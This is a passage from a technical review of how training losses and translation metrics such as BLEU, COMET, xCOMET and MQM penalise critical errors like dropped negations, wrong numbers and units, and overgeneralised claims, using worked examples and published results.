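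Suppose the logits for "Madrid" and "Paris" are 10 and 6 on the plain question, and 8 and 7 on the negated one. Adding "not" lowers Madrid's logit by 2 and raises Paris's by 1, but Madrid still leads. If the margin for Paris is set to half of Madrid's original lead of 4, β must be 2, which doubles both changes and gives targets of 6 for Madrid and 8 for Paris. Training moves the model's probabilities at the first token of its answer towards these targets, while another term penalises any change on plain questions. The unit of the loss is still a single token, but the penalty now depends on which wrong token the model prefers.

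After Gemma 3-12B was trained on one of the six benchmarks, the share of its answers that changed under negation rose from 58% to 97% on new questions from that benchmark and from 47% to 85% on the other five. Its average score on four tests of general ability fell only slightly, from 78.0 to 77.7.

Ordinary fine-tuning with cross-entropy changed about as many answers (97% and 87%), but largely by teaching the model a stock reply. On the training benchmark, one answer made up about 92% of its replies within a typical category. When the model's usual reply to negated questions was also the answer to be avoided, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the share of changed answers from 34% to 19%. The new objective raised it to 40%, so it still failed in most of these hardest cases. Two methods that directly lower the probability of the original answer, unlikelihood training and a form of preference training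 called DPO, changed nearly every answer on the training benchmark, but about half of the new answers were of the wrong kind.

### Numbers and units

Translation systems get numbers wrong more often when the numbers are written in words than in digits. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *As Easy as 1, 2, 3*, filled template sentences with random numbers in 25 formats and ran them through two commercial translation systems and a set of research models. They tested translation in both directions between English and German, Chinese, Tamil and Nepali, and passed a translation only if the number was exactly right. Average pass rates were 88% to 96% for whole numbers in digits, depending on the system, and 61% to 83% for numbers in words.

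The averages hide large differences between languages. One commercial system translated only 18% of whole numbers correctly from English into Nepali, but all of them into Tamil, which also has little training data. Some errors were lost digits, such as 1000009 becoming 100009 in Chinese. Others came from punctuation, as when two systems turned "9,756.001 miles" into "9.756.001" miles in German, which a German reader would read as more than nine million. In one unit error, "five decimetres" in Chinese became "five meters" in English, a tenfold error of the same kind as version (b).

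More recent language models still get numbers wrong. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models*, tested ten types of number between Chinese and English and found error rates of up to 20% for Llama 3.1 8B on numbers with large units such as "million". These numbers must be converted because Chinese counts in units of ten thousand, so 10.01 million becomes 1001 ten-thousands.

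*Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations* (Kaye, 2026) tested how well five models small enough to run on a home computer convert numbers, dates and times between English and German conventions. Each item was worth one point for the right value and one for the right format. The best model, Qwen3-4B, scored 92% for numbers into German and 88% into English. A model built for translation scored only 4% for dates into English, which is so low that the scoring software may have failed to read some of its answers. The scores don't measure how often models make dangerous errors, because a format mistake can be harmless. Results from such small models are also weak evidence about the strongest ones.

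Unit errors also appear in the tests that researchers use to compare models. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, examined English benchmarks that the commercial system DeepL had translated into 20 other languages. In a Slovenian mathematics problem, feet had become metres, which made the calculation invalid. The appendix includes a Danish law question in which a 200-acre tract later measures 200 hectares, about two and a half times as much, and a Slovenian history question in which "without resolve" became "with decision".

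GPT-5.2 flagged at least one error in the translated question for 63% of the answers analysed. That figure covers errors of every kind, including awkward style, and GPT-5.2 agreed only moderately with professional translators about where the errors were. Models were 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to answer correctly when the translation contained a flagged error, after allowing for whether they had solved the English original. The ranking of the models hardly changed, but a model's score in another language can be too low because of errors in the translated questions.

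### Quantifiers and degrees of certainty

The best evidence on quantifiers comes from summaries rather than translations. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for conclusions that had lost their quantifier ("children like sweets" could mean some, most or all children), changed from past to present tense, or turned from a finding into a recommendation.

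Broad conclusions were 26 to 73 percentage points more common in the summaries than in the original medical abstracts for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, depending on the prompt. For the Claude models, the difference was between −1 and 20 points. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in model summaries as in experts' summaries of the same articles. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion.

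The headline rates count a slight change, such as "was associated" to "is associated", as much as a serious one, such as "most" to "all". The most common shift, however, was the loss of a quantifier or other limit on who the claim covers. When GPT-4 Turbo summarised 200 abstracts, 51 summaries lost such a limit and 17 gained one. In a typical case, a trial found the diabetes drug dulaglutide better than a placebo at two doses over 26 weeks, and Llama 3.3 called it "an effective and safe treatment option". All these models date from early 2025 or before.

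Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that preference training is partly responsible, because human raters may favour confident, widely applicable answers. They did not test this, and the Claude models overgeneralised much less despite also going through preference training. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests another possible cause, that models find unquantified claims more credible than people do. Imitation alone could explain the overgeneralising, since 108 of the 200 original abstracts already contained a broad conclusion. The odds of a broad conclusion were also 76% lower when the models nearly always chose the most likely token than when they sampled more freely.

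Expressions of uncertainty may be becoming less common in the same way. According to *SciZoom* (2026), a benchmark for summarising scientific papers, words such as "may" and "possibly" became 22.8% rarer in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use. AI-assisted writing is a plausible cause, but a comparison over time can't rule out other changes in how researchers write.

### Is the loss to blame?

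Nearly all of these systems learned mainly through cross-entropy, so we can't tell from their error rates alone how much the loss contributes. But the loss can't be the whole explanation, because systems trained with the same standard loss made six times as many negation errors when translating from Turkish as from Finnish.

Tang and colleagues suspect that the training data causes these errors. Translators often rephrase a negation, writing "spend freely" for "not spare expense", and a model that sees many such pairs may learn only a weak link between negation words in the two languages. In 17.4% of the Chinese–English training pairs, only one side had a negation word, nearly always the Chinese side. By that count, about six in ten Chinese sentences with a negation word had none in their English translation. The true share is probably lower, because 30 of 100 pairs checked by hand were misclassified.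 Some of these were misclassified because the Chinese name for South Africa contains a character that can mean "not". They recommend filtering out the mismatched pairs, but they didn't train a model on the filtered data.

The fine-tuning results of Yoon and colleagues also suggest that training data contributes to negation errors. When the training examples included negated questions, fine-tuning with plain cross-entropy raised the share of changed answers from 47% to 87% on benchmarks not used in training. The model learned to respond to "not" with this loss, although it could do so by giving a stock reply.

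Architecture makes some difference. When Tang and colleagues trained three network architectures on the same English–German data, the transformer was consistently the best at telling a reference translation from a copy with the negation reversed. They found no sign that dropped negations fail to reach the part of the network that writes the translation, since nearly as much information flowed from them as from translated negations. The problem also changes as a model trains. Zhou and colleagues followed OLMo 2 through its training and found that accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early on and then partly recovered. The model therefore seems to learn its bias towards the original answer from next-token prediction, but this result doesn't show whether the loss or the training text is responsible.

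Wang and colleagues suspect that tokenisation causes errors with numbers, because the usual method cuts long numbers into pieces of varying length. That would explain a lost zero in 1000009, but not why numbers written as words, which contain no digits to cut, had the lowest pass rates. Numbers written as words are rarer in training texts and often need converting, so scarce data is the more likely cause of those errors.

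To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train translation models from scratch and change one thing at a time. They could remove the mismatched sentence pairs from one model's training data and the same number of random pairs from a control model's, since filtering also shrinks the data. They could split every number into single digits. They could also keep the data and tokens the same but give more weight to the loss on negations, numbers and units. They would have to keep the network, the length of training and the rule for choosing the output the same throughout.

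The explanations also predict different learning curves. If references with missing negations are the cause, the error rate should level off however long training continues, because cross-entropy trains the model to reproduce the omissions in its data. If the cause is that these errors add too little to the loss, the rate should keep falling slowly, and giving them more weight should make it fall faster.

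Such an experiment needs more than the 250 sentences per direction that Tang and colleagues checked for German. Researchers would need about 1,100 negated sentences per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 4% to 2% at the usual 5% significance level. They would need somewhat fewer if every model translated the same sentences.

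## Losses that weight tokens unequally

Cross-entropy can be modified to penalize some errors more than others, while the model still trains one token at a time. Most researchers who have tried this worked on digits, because the size of a numerical error is easy to define. Others give extra weight to tokens they consider important, or train the model away from particular wrong words.

### Wrong digits

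If the model gives "5" in the dosage sentence a probability of 0.6, the cross-entropy is 0.51 nats whether the remaining 0.4 is on "6" or on "9", although "9" is four times as large an error.

Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues (2024), in *Regress, Don’t Guess*, add a second term, the number token loss, that depends on the size of the error. It comes in two forms. With y for the value of the correct digit and p(v) for the probability of each digit v, they are

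squared error = (y − Σ p(v) × v)²

Wasserstein = Σ p(v) × |y − v|

The first form compares the correct digit with the model's average digit. The second takes the average distance of the model's predictions from the correct digit. Training minimises cross-entropy plus 0.3 times one of these terms.

In the squared form, errors on opposite sides of the correct digit cancel. If the correct digit is 4 and the model splits its probability evenly between 0 and 8, its average digit is 4 and the penalty is zero. Cross-entropy still penalises this prediction, but Zausinger and colleagues prefer the Wasserstein form because of this cancellation.

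*Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (Zuo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses another measure, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For each digit, r is the probability the model gave it minus the probability it should have had, so a "5" that should have had probability 1 and got 0.6 has an r of −0.4. The penalty is the sum of K(i, j) × r(i) × r(j) over all pairs of digits, where K measures how similar the two digits are. By default, K is 1 for a digit and itself, 0.88 for neighbours and 0.14 for digits four apart. A surplus on "6" therefore largely cancels the shortfall on "5", while a surplus on "9" cancels little of it. A further term penalises abrupt differences in r between neighbouring digits.

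Here are the penalties for three models that each give "5" a probability of 0.6. These figures leave out the weights on the extra terms and Zuo and colleagues' smoothing.

| Where the other 0.4 goes | Cross-entropy | Squared error | Wasserstein | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on "6" | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| All on "9" | 0.51 | 2.56 | 1.6 | 0.28 |
| Half on "1", half on "9" | 0.51 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.20 |

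The extra term also changes the gradient. If "6" and "9" each have a probability of 0.2, cross-entropy pushes both down with a gradient of 0.2. The weighted Wasserstein term adds nothing for "6" and 0.18 for "9", so a training step pushes "9" down almost twice as hard as "6".

In Zausinger and colleagues' main test, a small language model answered 75% of mathematics questions correctly with the Wasserstein term and 64% without it. A 3-billion-parameter model improved from 13.5% to 17.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance on a reading task did not change. *HouseholdBench* (2026), a test of how well models predict households' economic behaviour, also reports better predictions of numbers and probabilities when fine-tuning includes this loss.

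Zuo and colleagues got mixed results with the same loss. On GSM8K, it raised the accuracy of two Qwen2.5 models by about one point but lowered SmolLM3 3B's by nearly four and Llama 3 8B's by nearly eight. The last two models have single tokens for numbers up to 999, so a little probability on a distant number can dominate the penalty. Zausinger and colleagues had warned about this and recommended splitting numbers into digits. Multi-digit tokens can't be the whole explanation, because the larger Qwen model splits numbers into digits and still lost almost nine points on another set of word problems. The MMD loss beat cross-entropy on GSM8K by two to three points for all four models. It gained 9 to 28 points for models that read the time from pictures of clocks.

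### Does distance matter?

An experiment by Zuo and colleagues suggests that only part of these gains comes from the model learning that 6 is close to 5. They trained with the MMD term alone, first with the true values of the digits and then with the values shuffled, so that "5" might count as a neighbour of "1". Accuracy on clocks was 46.4% with cross-entropy, 68.0% with shuffled values and 68.6% with true ones. On GSM8K it was 55.0%, 56.2% and 57.2%. True values gave the best result on all five datasets, as Zuo and colleagues emphasise, but the margin over shuffled values was never more than one percentage point. Most of the gain on clocks, and about half of it on GSM8K, seems to come from putting more training pressure on digits in general.

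Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *DEL*, drop distance altogether. Their digit entropy loss treats each of the ten digits as a yes-or-no question, "is this the correct one?", and adds

Σ p(v) × b(v)

to the cross-entropy, where b(v) is the log loss on the yes-or-no question for digit v. The penalty on a wrong digit fades as its probability falls, and "6" and "9" count the same. Over seven mathematics benchmarks, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B was 68.3% with cross-entropy, 68.8% with the number token loss and 70.6% with theirs. When they put distance back into their loss for a smaller model, its average fell from 55.1% to 54.3%.

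They argue that digits often serve as symbols, as in dates and addresses, and that models' internal representations of digits show little numerical order. The right loss probably depends on the text. A dose of 6 mg is a smaller mistake than a dose of 9 mg, but a telephone number for a poison centre is useless if any digit is wrong.

### Whole numbers

A penalty applied to each digit separately can also fail to reflect how far the whole number is from the target. In *Advancing Sequential Numerical Prediction in Autoregressive Models*, Fei, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a target of 0.98. If the model's most probable tokens spell 1.01, three of the four are wrong, compared with only one if they spell 1.98, even though 1.01 is much closer to the target.

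Their loss gives leading digits more weight in the Wasserstein term. It then rebuilds the number X from the model's preferred digits, using an approximation that lets gradients through, and compares it with the correct number Y in two ways:

relative error = |X − Y| / max(X, Y)

magnitude error = log(max(X, Y) / min(X, Y))

The magnitude error is included because the relative error levels off as mistakes get larger. Writing 10 for 1 gives a relative error of 0.90 and writing 100 for 1 gives 0.99, while the magnitude error doubles from 2.30 to 4.61. Compared with cross-entropy, accuracy in arithmetic rose by 0 to 2.6 points in five models, and accuracy on clocks rose by 3 to 11 points in four. However, in Zuo and colleagues' timings, a training step took two to three times as long as with cross-entropy.

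Zheng and colleagues also use place weights, but apply them only to separate digits. By default, a ones digit has weight 1, a tens digit 3 and a hundreds digit 5. The first decimal place has weight 0.98, so the loss penalizes an error in the tenths nearly as much as one in the ones. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token-level Supervision*, argue that all digit-level penalties fail to account for the size of the complete number. They got better predictions by letting the model write the number and rewarding it for being close to the correct value.

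### Units and extra zeros

None of these losses covers units. The number token loss and the MMD loss are zero wherever the correct token is not a number, and the digit entropy loss applies only to digits and decimal points. Changing "mg" to "g", as in version (b), therefore gets the same penalty as under plain cross-entropy. Zheng and colleagues list unit conversion among the abilities their method doesn't address.

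The same restriction leaves out extra zeros. If a model writes "50 mg" for "5 mg", the "5" is right and the mistake comes at the next position, where the correct token is "mg". All three digit-level losses therefore add a penalty for giving probability to "6 mg", but not for giving it to "50 mg", a tenfold overdose.

The Wasserstein form could be extended to units. Zausinger and colleagues point out that any table of penalties between number tokens can replace the distance |y − v|. A similar table for units could set the penalty for "g" in place of "mg" at 3, because the two differ by three powers of ten, and the penalty for "milligrams" at 0. A model that gave "g" a probability of 0.3 would then incur a penalty of 0.9. In principle, the table could also include a high penalty for "take" in place of "not" and no penalty for "never". None of these groups has tried this, and the hard part would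 be filling in the table, because the harm a wrong word does depends on the sentence around it.

### Importance weights

A simpler approach multiplies the loss at each position by a weight w:

loss = −Σ w × log p(correct)

Plain cross-entropy gives every token a weight of 1. There is a good case for giving negations a higher weight. If negation words had a weight of 100, the improvement that lowered the mean loss by 0.001 nats in the earlier example would lower the loss by about 0.1 nats. It is hard, however, to choose which tokens should get the higher weight.

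Ruan and colleagues choose which tokens to train on by experiment. They have a model solve GSM8K problems and test each token in the solutions with a correct final answer. They replace the token with the model's second choice, let the model finish the solution from there, and check the new answer, then repeat the test with its third choice. If both answers are wrong, the token is critical. Replacing "calculate" with "determine" usually does no harm, so "calculate" is not critical. Fine-tuning uses only the critical tokens, which make up less than 12% of the total.

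This worked better than training on every token for all five models tested. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 59.2% on eleven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 52.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. Part of that gain comes from training on fewer tokens, since choosing the same number of tokens by the model's uncertainty gave 55.4%. Llama 3.1-8B gained only half a point.

In the dosage sentence, though, the test could give zero weight to "not", the word that matters. The model's second and third choices after "Most patients should" were "take" and "never". Because "never" keeps the meaning, at least one replacement succeeds, so "not" doesn't count as critical. The test finds words that the model can't replace, but a safety test would need to find words that it could replace with something harmful. Requiring only one replacement to fail would fix this, but it would mark many more tokens. The method also needs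 an automatic check of the result. Mathematics problems have a final answer to compare, but translation would need a detector of critical errors, and those are still unreliable on subtle cases.

### Weights from the model's own uncertainty

Other methods take the weight from the model's probabilities, which requires no extra checking. Dynamic fine-tuning, one of the methods Ruan and colleagues compared with theirs, multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model gives the correct token. This reduces the influence of surprising words, many of which are arbitrary choices of wording. In the dosage sentence, "not" has a probability of 0.6 and "per" has 0.2, so "not" gets three times the weight. But the weight is smallest where the model is most confidently wrong. If the model had given "not" a probability of only 0.01, the weight would also be 0.01, and the push towards "not" would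 be a hundred times weaker than with plain cross-entropy.

A weight can instead rise with entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability. Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Entropy Calibration*, show that these weights emphasise filler like "umm", which almost any word could replace. Weights that rise as the correct token becomes less likely have a similar problem, because they emphasise words like "essentially" where "basically" would do. In the dosage sentence, the entropy is 1.61 nats at "per" and about 1 nat at "not", so an entropy weight would put more emphasis on the harmless choice at "per".

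Yu and colleagues combine the two signals. They rank the tokens by probability and compare the correct token's rank with the rank expected if the model's probabilities were right. The correct token gets a high weight if it ranks low when the model is confident. This suits missing negations well, because the model is confident in "take" where the reference has "not". When they inserted noise into training texts, 26% of the noise tokens were in the most heavily weighted tenth of tokens, compared with 55% for entropy weights and 40% for probability weights.

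The effect on a negation would still be small, because the formula keeps the weight between 0.5 and 2. If the model gives "take" a probability of 0.98 and "not" a probability of 0.01, the weight on "not" is about 1.3.

### TF-IDF and the word "not"

TF-IDF is an old measure from search engines that picks out words that are frequent in one text and rare in others. Li, Larson and Leach (2026), in *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss*, use it to weight tokens, with the aim of making models memorise less of their training text. Their weight, before scaling to an average of 1, is

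count in this sequence × [log((1 + N) / (1 + n)) + 1]

where N is the number of recent sequences, 128 in their main setup, and n is the number of those that contain the token. The sequences are 256 tokens long.

The formula gives "not" a low weight. If "not" occurs once in a sequence and appears in half of the 128 sequences, its weight is 1.7, compared with 5.2 for a word that occurs once in that sequence and in no others. Li, Larson and Leach state that their method reduces the weight of common words such as "the", but it does not always do so, because the formula uses the raw count of a word in the sequence. If "the" occurs ten times in a sequence and appears in all the others, its weight is 10, about six times that of "not".

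Units can receive much higher weights. In a batch of mixed texts, "mg" has a weight of 41 if it occurs eight times in one leaflet and nowhere else. The weight would fall to 8 if every text in the batch were a leaflet with eight occurrences of "mg".

The method reduced memorisation. The longest passage that a model reproduced word for word was 14% shorter on average in their main comparison, and 58% shorter when they retrained all of a small model's parameters. They also tested summarising and question answering, where scores hardly changed, but not negation. They caution that low weights on function words might slow the learning of grammar in a model trained from scratch.

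### Training against a wrong word

Unlikelihood training penalises the model for giving probability to a specified wrong word. The penalty is −log(1 − p(wrong)), which is near zero when the wrong word is improbable and grows without limit as its probability approaches 1.

Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding by Understanding Not*, applied this to negation in BERT, an early model that fills in missing words. They took sentences from Wikipedia, such as "Humans have a rational soul", and negated them with grammatical rules. Then they showed BERT the original followed by "Humans do not have a rational ___" and penalised it for filling the gap with "soul". The original sentence is needed because a negated sentence may well be true in another context. In a second set of examples, they repeated the original sentence unchanged and trained BERT to keep its old predictions.

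After training with an unlikelihood penalty, BERT ranked the forbidden answer first less often on four sets of negated facts. The rates fell from 8.6% to 2.1%, 2.2% to 0.7%, 21.4% to 11.9% and 3.8% to 1.1%. For "iOS is not developed by", its first choice changed from "Apple" to "Microsoft". Some of the improvement came from training on the unchanged sentences, which alone lowered the first rate to 5.0% but did not lower the third.

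The benefit carried over unevenly to judging whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on negated examples rose from 65% to 74% on a small dataset, but by less than two points on two large ones. Hosseini and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on so many examples erased what the model had learned about negation.

For the dosage sentence, an unlikelihood penalty on "take" distinguishes the two alternatives that cross-entropy treats alike. In the earlier example, cross-entropy alone pushed "take" down six times as hard as "never". Adding the penalty raises that ratio to about 21.

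But "take" can be correct after "Most patients should", as in "Most patients should take no more than 5 mg per day", and the penalty would discourage that translation too. The method also doesn't teach the model what to write instead, a weakness that Yoon and colleagues' results on negated questions confirm.

### What a weight can't change

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, prove that a positive weight on the correct token's loss changes the size of the gradient at that position but not its direction. A weight of 10 on "not" multiplies every gradient there by ten, so the gradients for "take" and "never" stay in the same proportion. If the reference has lost its "not", a small weight weakens the push towards the error and a weight of zero removes it, but no positive weight reverses it. All positions share the model's parameters, so changing the token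 weights can still lead to a different model overall. The proof covers only the correct token's loss, so it doesn't apply to the digit losses or to unlikelihood training, which add terms for particular wrong tokens.

Weighting particular words also distorts the model's probabilities, because cross-entropy is no longer lowest when they match the true ones. Suppose every "not" in the training text has a weight of 10 and every other word has a weight of 1. Where 60% of writers would use "not", the loss is lowest when the model gives it a probability of 94%. Where only 10% would, the best probability is 53%, so a model that picks the most likely word would insert a negation that 90% of writers would leave out. The distortion is smaller when a clear source text makes the wrong word very unlikely, since a true probability of 0.1% becomes only 1%. Developers can avoid the problem by weighting positions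 where a negation is possible, so that "not" and "take" get the same weight if either could come next.

Giving negation errors more weight requires knowing where they could occur. A list of negation words, digits and units is easy to write, but it finds only the places where the reference contains one of them. If a model adds a "not" that the reference lacks, the correct token at that position is an ordinary word and gets no extra weight. A list of whole words also misses the "un" in "unbelievable", and it doesn't distinguish a "not" that reverses a dosage instruction from the one in "not only".

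## What translation metrics charge for a reversed meaning

BLEU, the best-known translation metric, gives a high score to version (a), which is missing "not", and a low score to the paraphrase (e). A metric scores a complete translation, so in principle it could give (e) full marks and (a) almost none.

### BLEU on the five versions

BLEU dates from 2002 and measures how many word sequences a translation shares with the reference. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, so "5 mg" is a 2-gram and "5 mg per day" is a 4-gram. For each length from one to four, BLEU takes the share p of the translation's n-grams that also occur in the reference. (A translation that repeats an n-gram gets credit for it only as often as the reference contains it.) The score is

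BLEU = length factor × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The length factor stops a system from scoring well by producing only the few words most likely to be correct. The factor is 1 if the translation is at least as long as the reference. Otherwise it is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the number of tokens in the reference and c is the number in the translation.

Version (a) has 11 tokens, all of which occur in the reference. Its only 2-gram not in the reference is "should take", so 9 of 10 match. Two of its 3-grams and three of its 4-grams contain "should take", so 7 of 9 and 5 of 8 match. The product of the four shares is 0.4375, and its fourth root is 0.81. Multiplying this by the length factor, e^(1 − 12/11) = 0.91, gives a score of 0.74.

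| Version | 1-grams | 2-grams | 3-grams | 4-grams | Length factor | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) "not" dropped | 11/11 | 9/10 | 7/9 | 5/8 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| (b) "mg" becomes "g" | 11/12 | 9/11 | 7/10 | 5/9 | 1 | 0.73 |
| (c) "Most" becomes "All" | 11/12 | 10/11 | 9/10 | 8/9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| (d) "per" becomes "each" | 11/12 | 9/11 | 7/10 | 6/9 | 1 | 0.77 |
| (e) correct paraphrase | 5/11 | 1/10 | 0/9 | 0/8 | 0.91 | 0 |

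The reversed limit in (a) lowers the score by 0.26, and the harmless synonym in (d) lowers it by 0.23. The correct paraphrase in (e) scores zero, because it shares no 3-gram with the reference and a single zero makes the product zero. Most software avoids this by smoothing, which replaces zero counts with small values. With the default smoothing in SacreBLEU, a standard program, (e) would score about 0.09.

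Version (c) scores highest only because of where its changed word appears. The first word of a sentence belongs to one n-gram of each length, while a word in the middle can belong to four 4-grams. The size of an error makes no difference, so "6 mg" and "50 mg" both lower the score by 0.27.

A second reference would raise the paraphrase's score. If (e) itself were the second reference, it would score 1, but (a) would also rise, from 0.74 to 0.81, because it would match one of the references in length and no longer incur the length penalty. Researchers rarely have more than one reference anyway, as Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) point out in *DEMETR*.

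Researchers usually compute BLEU over a whole test set, pooling the counts from all the sentences. Suppose a system translates 100 sentences like this one exactly as in the reference, except for one dropped "not". Its BLEU falls by 0.24 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) estimates that two systems must differ by 3 points before we can be 80% confident that human raters would also find a significant difference between them. One reversed instruction therefore lowers BLEU by far too little to show up in a comparison of systems.

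### Metrics trained on human ratings

Learned metrics replace word matching with a neural network. COMET-22, for example, converts the source, the translation and the reference into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content. It then uses them to predict the score that human raters would give. MetricX-25 also predicts human scores, using Gemma 3 12B, a language model that Google fine-tuned on ratings from 2015 to 2023. BERTScore, an earlier design, uses no ratings. It uses embeddings to pair each word of the translation with the most similar word of the reference.

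A network of this kind can recognise that (e) means the same as the reference. Its deduction for a missing "not" is harder to predict, because it depends on what the network learned from its training data.

Karpinska and colleagues built the DEMETR dataset to measure such deductions. They took Google's English translations of sentences in ten languages, corrected the bad ones, and then made one change to each. The dataset has about 31,000 examples covering 35 kinds of change, which range from trivial, such as removing the final full stop, to critical, such as turning "recommended" into "didn't recommend" or 1979 into 1997. A metric passes an example if it scores the original translation higher than the changed one, and fails if the two scores are equal.

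BLEU passed 80% of the examples with critical errors. Six of the seven learned metrics passed between 95% and 99%. The seventh, COMET-QE, which works without a reference, passed 84%, and it did no better than chance at distinguishing a translation from an unrelated sentence.

BLEU can miss serious errors because it scores a translation by counting the word sequences it shares with the reference. If the reference has "5 mg" and the translation has "5 milligrams", the word "milligrams" already matches nothing. Changing it to "grams" leaves every count the same, so the thousandfold overdose gets the same score as the correct dose.

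### Why the right order isn't enough

A metric can pass every one of these tests and still deduct too little for a dangerous error, because a pass requires only that the changed translation score lower by some amount, however small. Karpinska and colleagues therefore also measured the size of the deduction, as a fraction of what the metric deducts for an empty output:

z = [score(original) − score(changed)] / [score(original) − score(empty)]

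A z of 0.1 means that the change lowers the score a tenth as much as an empty translation would. The average z of the learned metrics ranged from 0.0038 to 0.07 for a wrong number and from 0.032 to 0.12 for an added word that changes the meaning. For repeating the last word of the sentence four times, an obvious error that misleads nobody, it ranged from 0.086 to 0.72.

These amounts matter when two translations differ in more than one way, as real translations nearly always do. BERTScore had a z of 0.044 for a wrong number and 0.33 for lowercasing the sentence. If one translation had the wrong dose and another had the right dose but was in lower case, BERTScore would usually score the first higher, even though it orders 98% of the critical pairs correctly. The same error can occur whenever someone uses a metric to choose among candidate translations or to train a translation model.

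A useful metric has to deduct much more for a reversal than for a harmless change, and in 2022 neither overlap metrics such as BLEU nor learned metrics did so reliably. If the original translation is the reference, BLEU's z for version (b) is 0.27 by the same formula, several times what any learned metric deducted for a wrong number, but its z for the harmless synonym in (d) is 0.23.

Karpinska and colleagues acknowledge that the z values are rough, because they depend on how heavily each metric penalizes an empty output. The values also come only from translations into English, in sentences of 15 to 25 words, and from metrics that newer ones have since replaced.

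### ACES

Moghe, Fazla and colleagues cover far more languages than DEMETR in *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets*. Their dataset, ACES, has 36,476 examples of 68 types of accuracy error in 146 language pairs, and they tested 47 metrics from the 2022 and 2023 WMT competitions on it. Each example pairs a better translation with one that contains the error being tested. In many examples the better translation also has flaws, so a metric has to rank one fault as worse than another, which DEMETR never required.

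No metric was best across all the error types. Reference-based neural metrics still gave higher scores to translations that share words with the reference, a weaker form of the bias that makes BLEU score (a) above (e). Most metrics also made little use of the source sentence, which matters when the reference is wrong. If a human translator has left out a "not", a metric that ignores the source will score a translation higher for leaving it out too.

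Moghe and colleagues also prompted language models from three families to act as judges, and the models did worse than metrics based on word overlap. That result is out of date. By 2025, GPT-4.1 was among the best in Lavie and colleagues' evaluation at ranking whole translation systems, though it remained weak at scoring single segments, which are passages of one or more sentences.

In the same evaluation, BLEU matched human raters' choice between two translations of a segment about as often as COMET-22 did (54.3% and 53.9%, averaged over 14 language pairs). Lavie and colleagues could not fully explain this, but found that COMET-type metrics look worse when the translation systems being tested were trained on them. Ordinary test sets contain few reversed meanings, so a metric can miss all of them and lose almost no agreement with raters. The similar scores therefore don't show that BLEU detects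 these errors as well as COMET-22 does.

### xCOMET and inserted errors

The strongest reply to these criticisms comes from Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023), in *XCOMET*. Their metric learns from two units at once. It predicts a score for the whole translation and also tags each token as correct or as part of a minor, major or critical error. In slightly simplified form, the loss for one translation is

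(1 − λ) × (human score − predicted score)² − λ × average of [α × log p(correct tag)]

The second term is cross-entropy on the tags, with an importance weight α for each severity grade. Training begins with λ at 0, on about a million ratings of whole sentences. The next phase adds marked error spans and raises λ to 0.98, and the last phase lowers it to about 0.06.

Guerreiro and colleagues suspected that metrics handle critical errors badly because the human data contain few of them. They therefore added DEMETR and artificial errors, such as translations replaced with unrelated sentences, to the training data.

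To test the result, the researchers took English translations from Chinese and Hebrew in which xCOMET found no errors, and used a program to insert one error in each. The larger of their two models missed 0.2% of the inserted negation errors in translations from Chinese and 4.9% in those from Hebrew. It missed 2.9% of the changed numbers in translations from Chinese and none in those from Hebrew. It tagged most of the inserted errors as critical. An error in a negation, number or name typically lowered the overall score by about 20 points out of 100.

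This answers part of the criticism, since earlier COMET metrics were known to be weak on numbers. It shows that learned metrics can detect a single reversed word if their training data contain enough examples. But the test was easy, because the inserted errors resembled some of the training data and each appeared in an otherwise clean translation. Chopra and colleagues' detector did nearly twice as well on a set with inserted errors as on the 2021 WMT data, which is a reason to expect worse results on errors that translation systems make themselves.

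The size of the deduction is open to question too. xCOMET converts its tags into penalty points, with 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 10 for a critical one, and then computes

error-based score = (25 − points) / 25

with a minimum of 0. One critical error gives 0.6. This score makes up only two-ninths of the final one, so by itself the critical tag lowers the final score by about 9 points out of 100. The rest of the typical 20-point drop must come from further tags or from the network's direct predictions. On a 25-point scale, a drop of 20% is 5 points, the price of one major error.

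### The price list behind the ratings

These penalties come from the MQM framework, and a metric that learns from MQM scores also learns the penalties. WMT (2025) set them for its 2025 evaluation task at 0.1 points for minor punctuation errors, 1 for other minor errors and 5 for major errors, and treated critical errors as major. An untranslated segment receives a fixed penalty of 25.

A translator who reverses a dose limit therefore loses as many points as one who makes five style errors or fifty punctuation errors. The scale also has no lower limit, so a segment with six major errors loses 30 points, more than if it were left untranslated.

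WMT (2026) dropped the critical grade. Participants in its error-detection task mark each error as minor if it leaves the core message intact, or major if it confuses or misrepresents the source. The organisers convert these marks to a score by subtracting 2.5 points from 100 for each minor error and 10 for each major one, with a minimum score of 0.

| Scheme | Minor | Major | Critical | Minor errors that cost as much as one reversed dose limit | Share of the penalty for a useless translation |
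|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT 2025, MQM | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20% |
| xCOMET's error-based score | 1 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 40% |
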